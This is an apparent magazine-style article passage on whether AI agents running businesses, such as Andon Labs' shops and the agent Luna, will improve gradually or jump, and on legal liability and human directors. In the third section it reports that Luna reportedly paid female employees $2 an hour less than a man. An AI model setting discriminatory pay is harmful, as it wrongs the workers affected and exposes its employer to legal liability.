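Results from real businesses suggest slow progress and so far don't favour a jump. Agents first lost money selling from a fridge, then made some money on a few vending machines, then lost money again when Andon Labs gave them harder businesses. This fits gradual improvement, but the results would look much the same if the agents lacked one essential ability, because easy businesses might never require it.

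Replaying a shop's decisions with new models would be a quicker way to find out than opening more shops. Andon Labs did this after the dismissal, replaying the same situation with seven leading models, News Anyway reports. A lab could record a few hundred real decisions from a shop, including routine ones such as how much bread to order, and test every new model on them within a day of its release. That would provide a dozen or more readings a year under the same conditions. It would not show how one decision affects the next, so the lab would still need an occasional trial in a real shop.

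### Who answers for the results?

Even if an AI suddenly became able to run companies, it couldn't legally take charge of most of them right away. Every British company must have at least one human director, and all directors must be human in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the staff and signed the shop's three-year lease.

These rules are weaker than they look. They require a person to serve as director, but one person can be a director of many companies. A director who approved whatever the AI proposed would meet the formal requirement, though the director would be taking a serious risk.

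That risk is the larger obstacle. Success reports that Luna set the pay of female employees $2 an hour below that of a man it had hired. If that is accurate, a court wouldn't accept "the AI did it" as the employer's defense, just as it wouldn't excuse a company for price-fixing by its vending machines. Firms that can't predict when their AI will break the law have good reason to keep people checking its decisions, which limits how fast they can move. In Banerjee and Singh's model, the top jobs are the hardest to automate for much the same reason.

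Banks, hospitals and other large employers would probably adopt AI agents gradually even if the agents' abilities jumped, because they would be held responsible for what the agents did. They have a lot to lose, regulators watch them closely, and insurers would want several years of claims data before offering them a reasonable price. They would also begin with the decisions that are easiest to reverse.

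Small online businesses have much less to slow them down. The owner of a limited company normally risks only the money they put into it. Somebody could set up 500 AI-run companies with $1,000 each, act as the director of all of them, and ordinarily lose at most $500,000. That would be reckless with today's agents, but sensible if even one in twenty companies made a good profit. A jump in ability could therefore bring thousands of tiny AI-run firms within months, while large companies were still getting legal advice.
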